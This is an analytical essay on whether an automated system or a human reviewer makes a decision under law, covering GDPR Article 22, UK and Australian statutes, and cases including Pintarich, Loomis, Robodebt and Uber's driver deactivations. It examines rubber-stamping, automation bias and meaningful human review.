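# When an AI system makes a decision and when it only advises: definitions in law, auditing and AI policy

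## Why it matters whether a system decides or advises

In automated decision-making (ADM), a computer system makes a decision about a person. Banks use it to approve or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and public authorities to work out who qualifies for a benefit. The system may be a machine-learning model or a simple list of rules.

Some AI systems act alone, while others produce a recommendation (a score, rank, label or proposed action) that a member of staff, the reviewer, should consider before the outcome becomes final. Organisations using the second kind usually say that the person decides and the system advises. Whether that is true matters because several legal regimes protect people against decisions that a system takes, but drop the protection when a human decides with the system's help. The same model, producing the same result from the same data, can therefore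 be subject to strict rules in one office but not in another.

### One refusal, five steps

An imaginary benefits office receives 1,000 applications for housing support in a month. A program gathers data on each applicant, such as declared income, tax records and earlier claims. A model uses the data to score how likely the claim is to fail the eligibility rules, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then recommends payment for scores below 70 and refusal for scores of 70 or above. This month it recommends paying 800 applicants and refusing 200. An officer sees each recommendation on a screen and confirms or changes it. The payment system then sends the applicant money or a letter of refusal.

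One of the 200 is an applicant whose tax record still shows the salary from a job she has lost. Her score is 74, the officer clicks "confirm", and the letter goes out. Who or what made the decision, and at which step?

Most people would say the officer makes the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a causal analysis of the places humans occupy in AI systems, gives that answer some support. It treats a person's endorsement as a gate if the output cannot take effect without it, even when endorsing has become routine. On the same analysis, whether such a gate takes a decision outside the legal rules on automation is a separate question of interpretation.

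The score may count as a decision too. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets "decision" broadly. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A score of 74 fits that definition about as well as the refusal does. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

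A system's recommendation may itself be the decision. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, consider a search tool that helps an official settle a welfare claim by finding similar earlier claims. They find nothing in the text of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, to show that only the last decision in a chain counts. On their reading, the law can apply to an automated decision alone, even if a human decision follows it.

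The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that decision-support tools determine which data are relevant and draw inferences from them before a reviewer sees anything. This step harmed the applicant with the old salary.

The ICO's draft supports two answers to whether the manager who chose 70 as the threshold made the decision. Under the draft, a business that settles in advance which payment cards it accepts has made the decision itself, and the till only applies it. But designing or building a system does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before anyone's case comes up. These positions are consistent only if applying a rule differs from evaluating a person, and a cut-off on a predictive score involves some of both.

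The execution of a decision matters mainly for the timing of human involvement. The ICO wants a human to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while it can still be changed. If an officer opens the file only after a complaint, that is too late. The ICO also warns in *What is ADM?* (2026) that an organisation that misidentifies the decision is more likely to misjudge whether a human took part at the right point.

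The system can decide for some of the 1,000 applicants and only advise on others. The office could pay the 800 automatically and send only the proposed refusals to an officer. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, list this selective automation among five complications for the European rule, because human input that looks adequate across a whole population can be absent for some group within it. Some designers instead bar the system from imposing harmful outcomes on its own. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review but not reject anyone by itself. This works only if the reviewers reach the end of the queue. If the money runs out at place 600, the household at 601 is in effect refused, although nobody decided to refuse it.

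### What hangs on the answer

If the system decided, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires four safeguards, which *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) lists. The office must give the applicant information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions apply if the decision uses specially protected data, such as health data. The GDPR is stricter still and, on the prevailing reading, forbids such decisions by default, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

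If the officer made the decision instead, none of those duties follows. Binns and Gallo write in *Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 post for the ICO, that AI systems that only support human decisions are not subject to the GDPR's strict conditions, but that the conditions still apply if the human merely rubber-stamps the system's output. The applicant keeps her general data protection rights, since the office still needs a legal basis for using her data and must be open about the use, but she loses the specific right to have a person review the decision.

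What the duty to explain requires also depends on whether the system decides or advises. An officer who made the decision can give her own reasons, but if the score was the decision, the reasons have to be found in the model, and perhaps obtained from an outside supplier who built it. Bygrave (2000) concluded in *Minding the machine* that the older European right to know the logic of an automated decision in practice requires the organisation to understand the automated steps itself and keep documentation of them ready.

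Liability is less clear. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a human to deflect accountability for what the system does. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes human decision-makers who follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. If both happen in the same office, management can blame the officer who signed the decision, while the officer blames the system's score.

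Some rules depend less on the distinction, or not at all. The EU's AI Act, in a provision that *AllotNet* quotes, classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons" for essential benefits. The benefits office's model evaluates eligibility whether or not an officer signs the decision.

### The nominal human

At one minute per file, an officer can confirm 1,000 recommendations in under seventeen hours. That is much less work than running notices, explanations, appeals and fresh reviews for every applicant who wants one. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites critics of the UK Act who say that it creates an incentive for token human involvement, and Davis and Schwemer note that commentators on the GDPR have called its "solely automated" condition a loophole. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coined the title of *Humanwashing*, on the model of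 "greenwashing", to describe talk of a "human in the loop" that serves mostly to make a system look safe. Organisations can also rely on token involvement in good faith, because they believe that human supervision of a system means there is no automated decision-making, which the EDPS lists as a common misconception.

A public register can record the claim that a human makes the decision without testing it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool for benefits caseworkers. According to its entry in an algorithm register, the tool decides nothing and the caseworker has the final say. One participant in the study objected that the entry could not show the conditions caseworkers work under. They might be short of time, and those who departed from Avola's recommendation might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check, while those who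 followed it would not. This scenario came from a mapping exercise, not from measuring what caseworkers do.

A reviewer rubber-stamps a system's recommendations by confirming them without an assessment that could have changed the outcome. Rubber-stamping often goes with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. Rubber-stamping and automation bias can also occur separately, since a reviewer with no particular trust in the system may rubber-stamp because the queue is long, and a biased reviewer may study the file and still defer to the system.

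The most obvious measure, the override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers change), does not show the error-catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct). Suppose the officers in the benefits office change 10 of the 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 1%. If 50 recommendations were wrong and only 5 of the changes corrected an error, the error-catch rate is 10%. If only 10 were wrong and the officers corrected them all, it is 100%.

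In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say and frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats this as a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but careful officers would also frequently agree with an accurate tool.

### Where the rule came from

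The distinction between deciding and advising predates most of the technology and appears in France's data protection law of 1978. That law followed a scandal over SAFARI, a system the French government planned to use to link its files on every citizen through a single identifier. According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), a 1976 government draft banned automated decisions by courts and public administration, and parliament extended the ban to private bodies. The legislators had "crime coefficients" in the United States in mind, and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The final text, Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from using automated profiles, even as advice, in rulings that appraised human conduct. Administrative and private decisions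 could draw on such a profile, but not as their only basis. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

The weaker standard spread. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated them, and Article 22 of the GDPR kept the rule in 2016. The European Commission's reasons for the directive were broader than "solely" suggests. It worried that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow", and also that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a result with an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". The second worry concerns officials who take a system's advice. Bygrave closed part of the gap by reading "solely" in a relative sense, so that a decision formally attributed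 to a person still counts as automated if nobody actively assessed the machine's result before it became final.

### Four criteria and six positions

A good definition should not count nominal review as a human decision. If an officer confirms 1,000 recommendations without opening a file, the definition should not credit her with 1,000 decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

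However, a rule should not penalize justified agreement. An officer who reads every file and accepts 990 recommendations because they are right has done her job. Counting her as a rubber stamp would push her to overturn good recommendations just to appear independent.

An applicant, a court or a regulator must also be able to check the officer's part in the decision. They cannot observe her thinking, so they need evidence of what she did. EDPS (2026) therefore calls for clearly defined and properly documented oversight in its checklist on human intervention.

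The definition should also be hard to evade. Bygrave observed that labelling a process "advice" does not take it outside the directive. A subtler evasion is to automate the early stages and keep a human at the last one. In a Jotwell review of Binns and Veale's paper, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt called this perhaps the most significant of the complications they identify, because a law that applies only to the final decision leaves out the earlier automated ones that shaped the human's options.

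These criteria conflict. An outsider can easily check whether officers spend three minutes on each file, but an officer can just as easily spend that time without reading the file. A test of what the officer actually thought would distinguish rubber-stamping from honest agreement, but no outsider could apply it.

There are six competing ways to determine whether a system decides or advises. Under the most formal, the decision belongs to whoever holds the legal power to make it, so an officer decides even if she never reads the file. Under an involvement test, which European data protection law uses, the system decides if no person took a meaningful part. An influence test applies a rule once the system's output shapes the outcome to a stated degree, even if a person signs. Auditors look for operating effectiveness, which means evidence that the human review worked in practice over a period,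 not just that it was well designed. In AI policy, systems are often graded by how much autonomy people have delegated to them. Under the philosophy of meaningful human control, people remain in charge only while outcomes respond to the reasons of identifiable humans who understand the system and can answer for it.

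## The decision belongs to whoever holds the legal power to make it

On the most formal view, the decision to refuse the benefits claim belongs to the officer, or more exactly to the minister whose power she exercises, whatever the software did. Legislation or a formal delegation names the person who may refuse a claim. What she read and how long she took may affect whether the decision was lawful, but not whose decision it was.

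The law does not expect the people it names to do all the thinking themselves. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that ministers cannot personally exercise all the powers that statutes give them. Officials act in their place, and the act counts as the minister's own even if the minister never saw the file. The minister answers to Parliament for it. A defender of the view that a decision belongs to whoever holds the legal power can therefore ask why it should matter if a computer did the work instead of an official.

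The view is also practical. Because legislation assigns authority in advance, the applicant with the old salary on her tax record knows whose decision to appeal against, without having to find out how the model works or what the officer was thinking. The office cannot disown the refusal by blaming the score, and anyone can check who holds the power by reading the Act and the delegation. Because only legal power matters on this view, an officer who agrees with the model for good reasons still counts as making the decision, but so does one who rubber-stamps the file.

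### The letter that nobody read

An Australian tax dispute shows that holding the legal power to decide may not be enough. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and an officer discussed the request with both men. On 8 December the office sent Pintarich a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him money, and he paid on time. The office later maintained that he still owed the rest of the interest, and in May 2016 it waived only part of that amount.

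The officer had keyed details into a computer template, which generated the letter and sent it from another location. He had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest got in. He thought he had agreed to take payment of the tax while the office considered the interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than A$75,000.

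In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again. All three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed with him on the letter's natural meaning, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. The judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation unlikely to arise very often.

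The majority took their test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal, where nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind and the dispute was about when his ruling became final. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that case was a poor guide to Pintarich's. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. The officer had the authority and was doing his job. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter, gets back a wrong version and signs it without checking. He added that the expectation of a human mental process might be fast becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions and involved people only on review.

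In October 2018, the High Court declined to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's ruling stood.

None of the judges treated the template software as the decision-maker. They disagreed about what turns an authorised person's act into a decision, and Kerr's answer is closer to the pure authority view. The majority's test requires evidence of what somebody thought, which that view was supposed to make unnecessary. In this case the evidence helped the agency, which avoided being bound by an apparent promise by showing that its own officer had not considered the matter.

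Under the majority's test, if a program sends out a refusal that no official has considered, and no statute provides for this, neither a person nor the system may have made a legally effective decision. The officer who clicks "confirm" is a harder case, because she at least concludes that the recommendation can stand, and the majority did not say how much thought a mental process requires. In *Struggling to combat the code*, Sinclair (2025) describes whether a decision needs human thought as an existing ambiguity in administrative law that automation has made worse.

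### When a statute lets the computer decide

Legislation can fill this gap. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs "under the Minister's control" to make decisions and exercise powers, and treats the minister as having made the programs' decisions (reproduced in Migration Alliance, *DIBP administrative decisions by computer*, 2014). The section dates from 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. When a senator asked in 2012 what authority the government had for using a computer program in SkillSelect, its system for inviting skilled migrants to apply for visas, the immigration department cited this section (Parliament of Australia, *Question Taken on Notice*, 2012).

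Lawyers call this a deeming clause because it treats something as true whether or not it is. For the decisions it covers, nobody has to prove that an official thought about the case.

In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make a benefits decision on the Secretary of State's behalf. The section does not treat the computer's decision as the officer's own. It makes the officer responsible for running the computer, which is arguably a narrower duty than answering for each refusal.

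British officials have nonetheless used the authority view to deny that automated decisions exist. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, records that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, maintained that it made no automated decisions. The department argued that automation only replaced rules-based processing steps, while the Secretary of State made the decisions, as the law required. But section 2 expressly allows a computer to make such decisions. JUSTICE also found that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors. Even if the department was right that the decisions were the Secretary of State's, that would not show whether a person had considered any of them.

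Australia's drafting rules have the same weakness. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for agencies preparing new legislation, calls for express statutory authority if a system will make administrative decisions. The legislation must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility. This person is usually the minister or someone senior, such as the head of the department, and may never see a case. The guidance also counts systems that only recommend decisions as automated decision-making, but does not say that they need express authority. An agency could therefore avoid that requirement by having an officer sign the decisions.

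### Scores that may inform but not determine

Some courts and legislatures try to protect the authorised person's role by limiting how the system's output may be used. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had seen a report that rated Loomis high on all three risk scales of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret.

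The court upheld the sentence but set conditions for future use of COMPAS scores. Judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether a person can safely stay in the community, and the judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, including that the scores rest on group data and that studies have raised questions about bias against minority offenders.

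It is hard to tell whether a judge has complied. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Supreme Court accepted that other factors supported the sentence, and they may well have. But a judge swayed by the score could have listed the same factors in good faith. The judge held the legal authority throughout, but his explanation could not show how much the score had contributed.

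Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care when a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination. That person must consider, among other things, the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A physician who approves a batch of denials without opening the records therefore breaks the law, even if she holds the right licence, but the law can be enforced only if someone discovers the violation.

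### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the main objection to the authority view in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and those behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. An officer who has one minute for each of 1,000 files is in a similar position, because the office can point to her signature even though she chose neither the model nor the time limit.

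Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, shows how little legal authority can mean even when people at the top hold it. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked fortnightly figures, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year. A woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so the system would calculate that she had been overpaid. She would then have to prove it wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before.

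Australian law was clear about who held the power. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, titled "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions" in Services Australia's *Social Security Guide*, already treated the computer's decisions as the Secretary's. The Secretary, the department's most senior official, would not have seen individual cases. In 2021 a Federal Court judge approving the settlement of a class action found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission also found the scheme unlawful in 2023. Robodebt does not fit Elish's metaphor neatly, because no junior officer took the blame and for years the burden fell mainly on the people who received the demands.

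In a newer Australian case, the Integrated Assessment Tool has classified older people's needs for home care funding since November 2025. A trained assessor carries out the assessment but cannot change the classification, even if she thinks it is wrong. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* covers a Senate hearing at which Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for. People had made 989 requests for review by June 2026, according to HelloCare (2026), against 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. The tool arrived together with a new Aged Care Act, so the increase may have other causes. The outcomes are better evidence. Reviewers upheld 92 classifications and changed or set aside 132, according to figures from the Aged Care Guide. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, so this is not the tool's general error rate.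 Still, many people needed a formal review to correct a classification that an assessor might have corrected on the spot.

### What the signature requires

Defenders of the authority view can reply that the law requires an authorised person to do more than sign. In English law, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976) is the leading case on the duty to inquire. A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to end selective schooling, and the minister ordered it to carry the plan out. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had no adequate basis for finding that the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock explained that decision-makers must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it.

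*AI in local decision making*, a briefing by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies the duty to AI. An authority that cannot explain where a system's key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they are, may struggle to defend the decision. In the benefits office, the duty might require the officer to find out that a score of 74 is based on last year's salary and to ask whether the applicant still earns it. She cannot simply let the system's output replace her own judgment. In a 2005 case about herbal medicines, the Court of Appeal held that the law does not treat ministers as knowing everything their civil servants know. Ministers must learn enough themselves to take the legally relevant matters into account. It would be strange, then, to treat an officer as knowing everything in a model's data.

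Other public law duties support the same conclusion. Counsel's *Good decision making* warns that if nobody oversees an automated benefits system, the department may have unlawfully delegated its authority or tied its discretion to a fixed rule. Where the law requires reasons, an officer who can offer only the score may struggle to explain the refusal.

Robodebt gives this reply some support. In 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared the demand against her invalid. The information before the decision-maker, which relied on averaged income, could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the debt. The court did not need to settle whether a person or a computer had raised the debt, because whoever held the legal power to raise it had no proper basis for using that power.

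But this came some four years after the scheme began, and only because someone sued. The duty to inquire is also limited, because English courts let the authority judge how much inquiry a case needs and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiry it made. A minute per file may pass that test if the files are simple. Written reasons don't prove that an officer questioned a recommendation, since she can write plausible ones without doing so. These duties make the signature mean more when a court examines it, but we would need evidence about reviewers, not legal doctrine, to know whether they change what officers do with the other 999 files.

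### Australia's unfinished reform

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported.

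On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes her complaint that the government "has not implemented these recommendations", while automation spreads to disability support, social payments and immigration. The bill would require transparency about where agencies use automation, a right to review, and human oversight with power to override the system in high-risk cases. By then, the government had conceded an override in aged care only for results that are "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

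According to a summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would also generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements. It would leave other laws to authorise automation, so the immigration minister would still answer for a computer program's visa decisions under section 495A. In high-risk cases, the department would also need someone with the power to change those decisions.

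## The system decides when no person is meaningfully involved

Under European data protection law, whether the officer or the system decided to refuse a housing claim depends mainly on what the officer did with the file before the refusal took effect. If she did nothing meaningful, the system made the decision, even though a statute names her as the person with the power to refuse the claim and she signed the letter.

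Unlike the authority view, this involvement test treats a decision as the system's when an officer only rubber-stamps it. To apply the test, somebody has to find out what the officer did.

### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) provide the standard reading of what counts as a decision, as solely automated processing, and as a serious enough effect. The Working Party was the joint advisory body of the EU's national data protection regulators, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines.

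The GDPR does not define a decision. The Working Party distinguishes decisions from profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone or predict what they will do. A data broker that sorts people into market segments is profiling them, but whether it also decides anything about them depends on the circumstances. Since *SCHUFA*, profiles and decisions have been harder to separate, because a credit score can be both.

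For the second condition, the Working Party contrasts two online loan applications. In one, a person uses an automatically produced profile to decide whether to lend. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant gets the answer without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human. Article 22 covers only the second. The regulators added the word "meaningful", which is not in Article 22, because otherwise a lender could avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve each decision. Bygrave had read "solely" in the older directive in much the same way.

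The housing refusal easily meets the third condition, since the Working Party lists denial of housing benefit among its examples of a legal effect. If a decision doesn't change anyone's legal position, the Working Party looks for a similarly significant impact, for instance on a person's access to credit, health services, work or education. Most targeted advertising doesn't have such an impact, but repeated advertisements for high-interest loans, aimed at someone known to be in financial trouble, might.

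Courts have disagreed about this condition too. Uber's software groups nearby drivers and passengers and works out the best match. Van Helden (2021) explains in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* that the court accepted that the matching influenced drivers' work but did not consider the influence significant. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in 2023. According to Biber (2024) in *Between Humans and Machines*, it treated assigning rides and calculating prices, among other processes, as automated decisions. The appeal court's view is easier to defend for drivers who live off the app, because one missed ride costs them little but the same software allocates all their rides.

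Lawyers have also argued over whether Article 22 is a right or a ban. If it is only a right, an applicant has to discover that a machine refused her and then object. The Article 29 Working Party reads it as a general prohibition that protects her whether or not she acts. Its main argument comes from recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which says that such decisions "should be allowed" where the law authorises them, a contract makes them necessary or the person explicitly consents. That wording would make little sense if organisations were already free to make these decisions. On this reading, an organisation whose human reviewers have only a nominal role is breaking the law unless one of the exceptions applies.

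### Authority, competence and token gestures

In the Working Party's example of a decision that falls outside Article 22, a system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it, takes account of other factors and makes the final decision. If someone instead routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the Working Party regards the human involvement as fabricated and the decision as still fully automated.

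For cases in between, the guidelines require meaningful oversight, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In the benefits office, an officer who needs a manager's permission to depart from the recommendation may lack the authority. An officer who takes a score of 74 to mean that the applicant is probably lying lacks the competence, because the model estimates whether a claim will fail the eligibility rules, not whether the applicant is dishonest.

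The requirement to consider all the relevant data matters most to the applicant who has lost her job. If the officer checks the score against the tax record, the two will match, because the model used the same record. The officer will find the mistake only by looking at something the model did not have, such as a recent payslip or the applicant's own account.

"Actual influence" is a less apt phrase. The Working Party surely meant that an officer's assessment could have changed the outcome if she had found something wrong. Read literally, though, the phrase requires a changed result, so an officer who studies 200 proposed refusals and agrees with every one would be treated the same as an officer who studied none of them. The intended meaning is more sensible, but it is much harder to prove that an assessment could have changed the outcome than that it did.

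In its guidelines, the Working Party does ask organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The record goes in the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them, which the GDPR requires before any high-risk processing begins. It can be evidence that the officer was supposed to review each file, but it can't show that she did.

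### One review procedure, two verdicts

Uber's dispute with several drivers tested the difference. Uber had permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to van Helden, it accused them of tricks such as posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or manipulating the app to spot more expensive rides before accepting them. The drivers said that software had dismissed them.

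Uber said that its software flagged possible fraud and a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience. It said two members of that team had to agree before an account was closed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as showing meaningful human intervention, and the drivers lost.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the outcome for three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that its protocols told staff to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. As written, this procedure closely matched the Working Party's example of a decision that is not solely automated. But the court asked what staff had done in practice, and Uber did not explain how they had influenced these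 particular decisions. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary from a labour research foundation, adds that the investigators worked in Kraków. The court saw no evidence that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". There were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

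The court reached the opposite conclusion about the fourth driver. It held that actual human intervention was sufficiently plausible because Uber said, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account.

Once the drivers had challenged the decisions, Uber had to show that a real review had taken place, and it could not. This is fair, since only the company could know what had happened in Kraków. The court also gave great weight to personal contact, which is a good sign of an assessment but does not prove one. An investigator could clear or convict a driver after an hour with the trip data, without calling the driver, while another could read out a script and ignore the answers. An interview does leave a record that a court can check.

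The court decided two related cases on the same day, one of them against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. British drivers had asked Ola for information such as its "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how it allocated rides. WageIndicator reports that Ola had wrongly refused, and that the court again required human monitoring to be more than token. The drivers were entitled to enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Uber and Ola both argued that the information was a trade secret, but the court found that this could not justify withholding everything.

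The court confined this right to an explanation, like Article 22, to fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three rulings. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which granted a similar request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. He argues that people also have an interest in an explanation when a human makes the final decision but an algorithm has played a crucial supporting part. The interview with the Uber driver made the decision a human one, so the driver's claim under Article 22 failed, and the claim for information about the system's logic failed as well.

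The EU's AI Act has since filled part of this gap. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain significant decisions based on its output, even if those decisions were not fully automated.

The other drivers won, but they did not get their information quickly. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

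### The €825 million fine

A much larger case against Uber followed in 2026, but it is less informative about weak human review than its size might suggest. In August, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions about drivers and failing to inform them properly. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the decision was made on 17 August and the fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

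According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began in France, where 171 Uber drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French regulator passed the matter to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

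*Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, explains that these counted as automated decisions because there was a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority therefore did not have to say how much review is enough, as the appeal court had done in 2023. A company whose staff glance at each case for ten seconds could not tell from this decision whether that was enough.

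The regulator treated a temporary automatic suspension as a decision in its own right, because a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money through Uber. A company might see the suspension as only a precaution and think the real decision comes after a person has reviewed the case. If the ruling stands, later review by a person will not make up for a harmful first step that the system took alone.

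The fine may be overturned. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet. Uber calls the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), it said its policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute decisions. A Dutch court may also have to examine the everyday running of the app, because WIE International, a foundation suing on behalf of drivers, alleges that Uber's automated setting of pay and allocation of rides also breach Article 22.

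### Britain puts the word in the statute

The UK has moved "meaningful" from guidance into law. Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision as solely automated if an organisation took it with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a note on the 2025 reform by the law firm Kennedys, points out that Parliament did not explain what makes involvement meaningful.

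The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 sets out five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome. She should be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She needs enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. She should also consider the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

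An officer with one minute per file might meet the criteria about influence and authority on her first day, because they describe her job. Whether she also meets the criteria about assessing the decision and taking the data into account depends on what she does with each file. The ICO wants the reviewer to apply the criteria every time she makes a decision about a person.

This is why spot checks are not enough. Suppose an officer in the benefits office examines 20 of the 200 proposed refusals, and the software sends out the other 180. Those 180 are automated decisions, however carefully she examined the 20. The 800 payments are quite possibly automated decisions too, because the ICO counts approving a benefit as a legal effect, just like refusing one. Spot checks may still be a good way to find out how well a system works.

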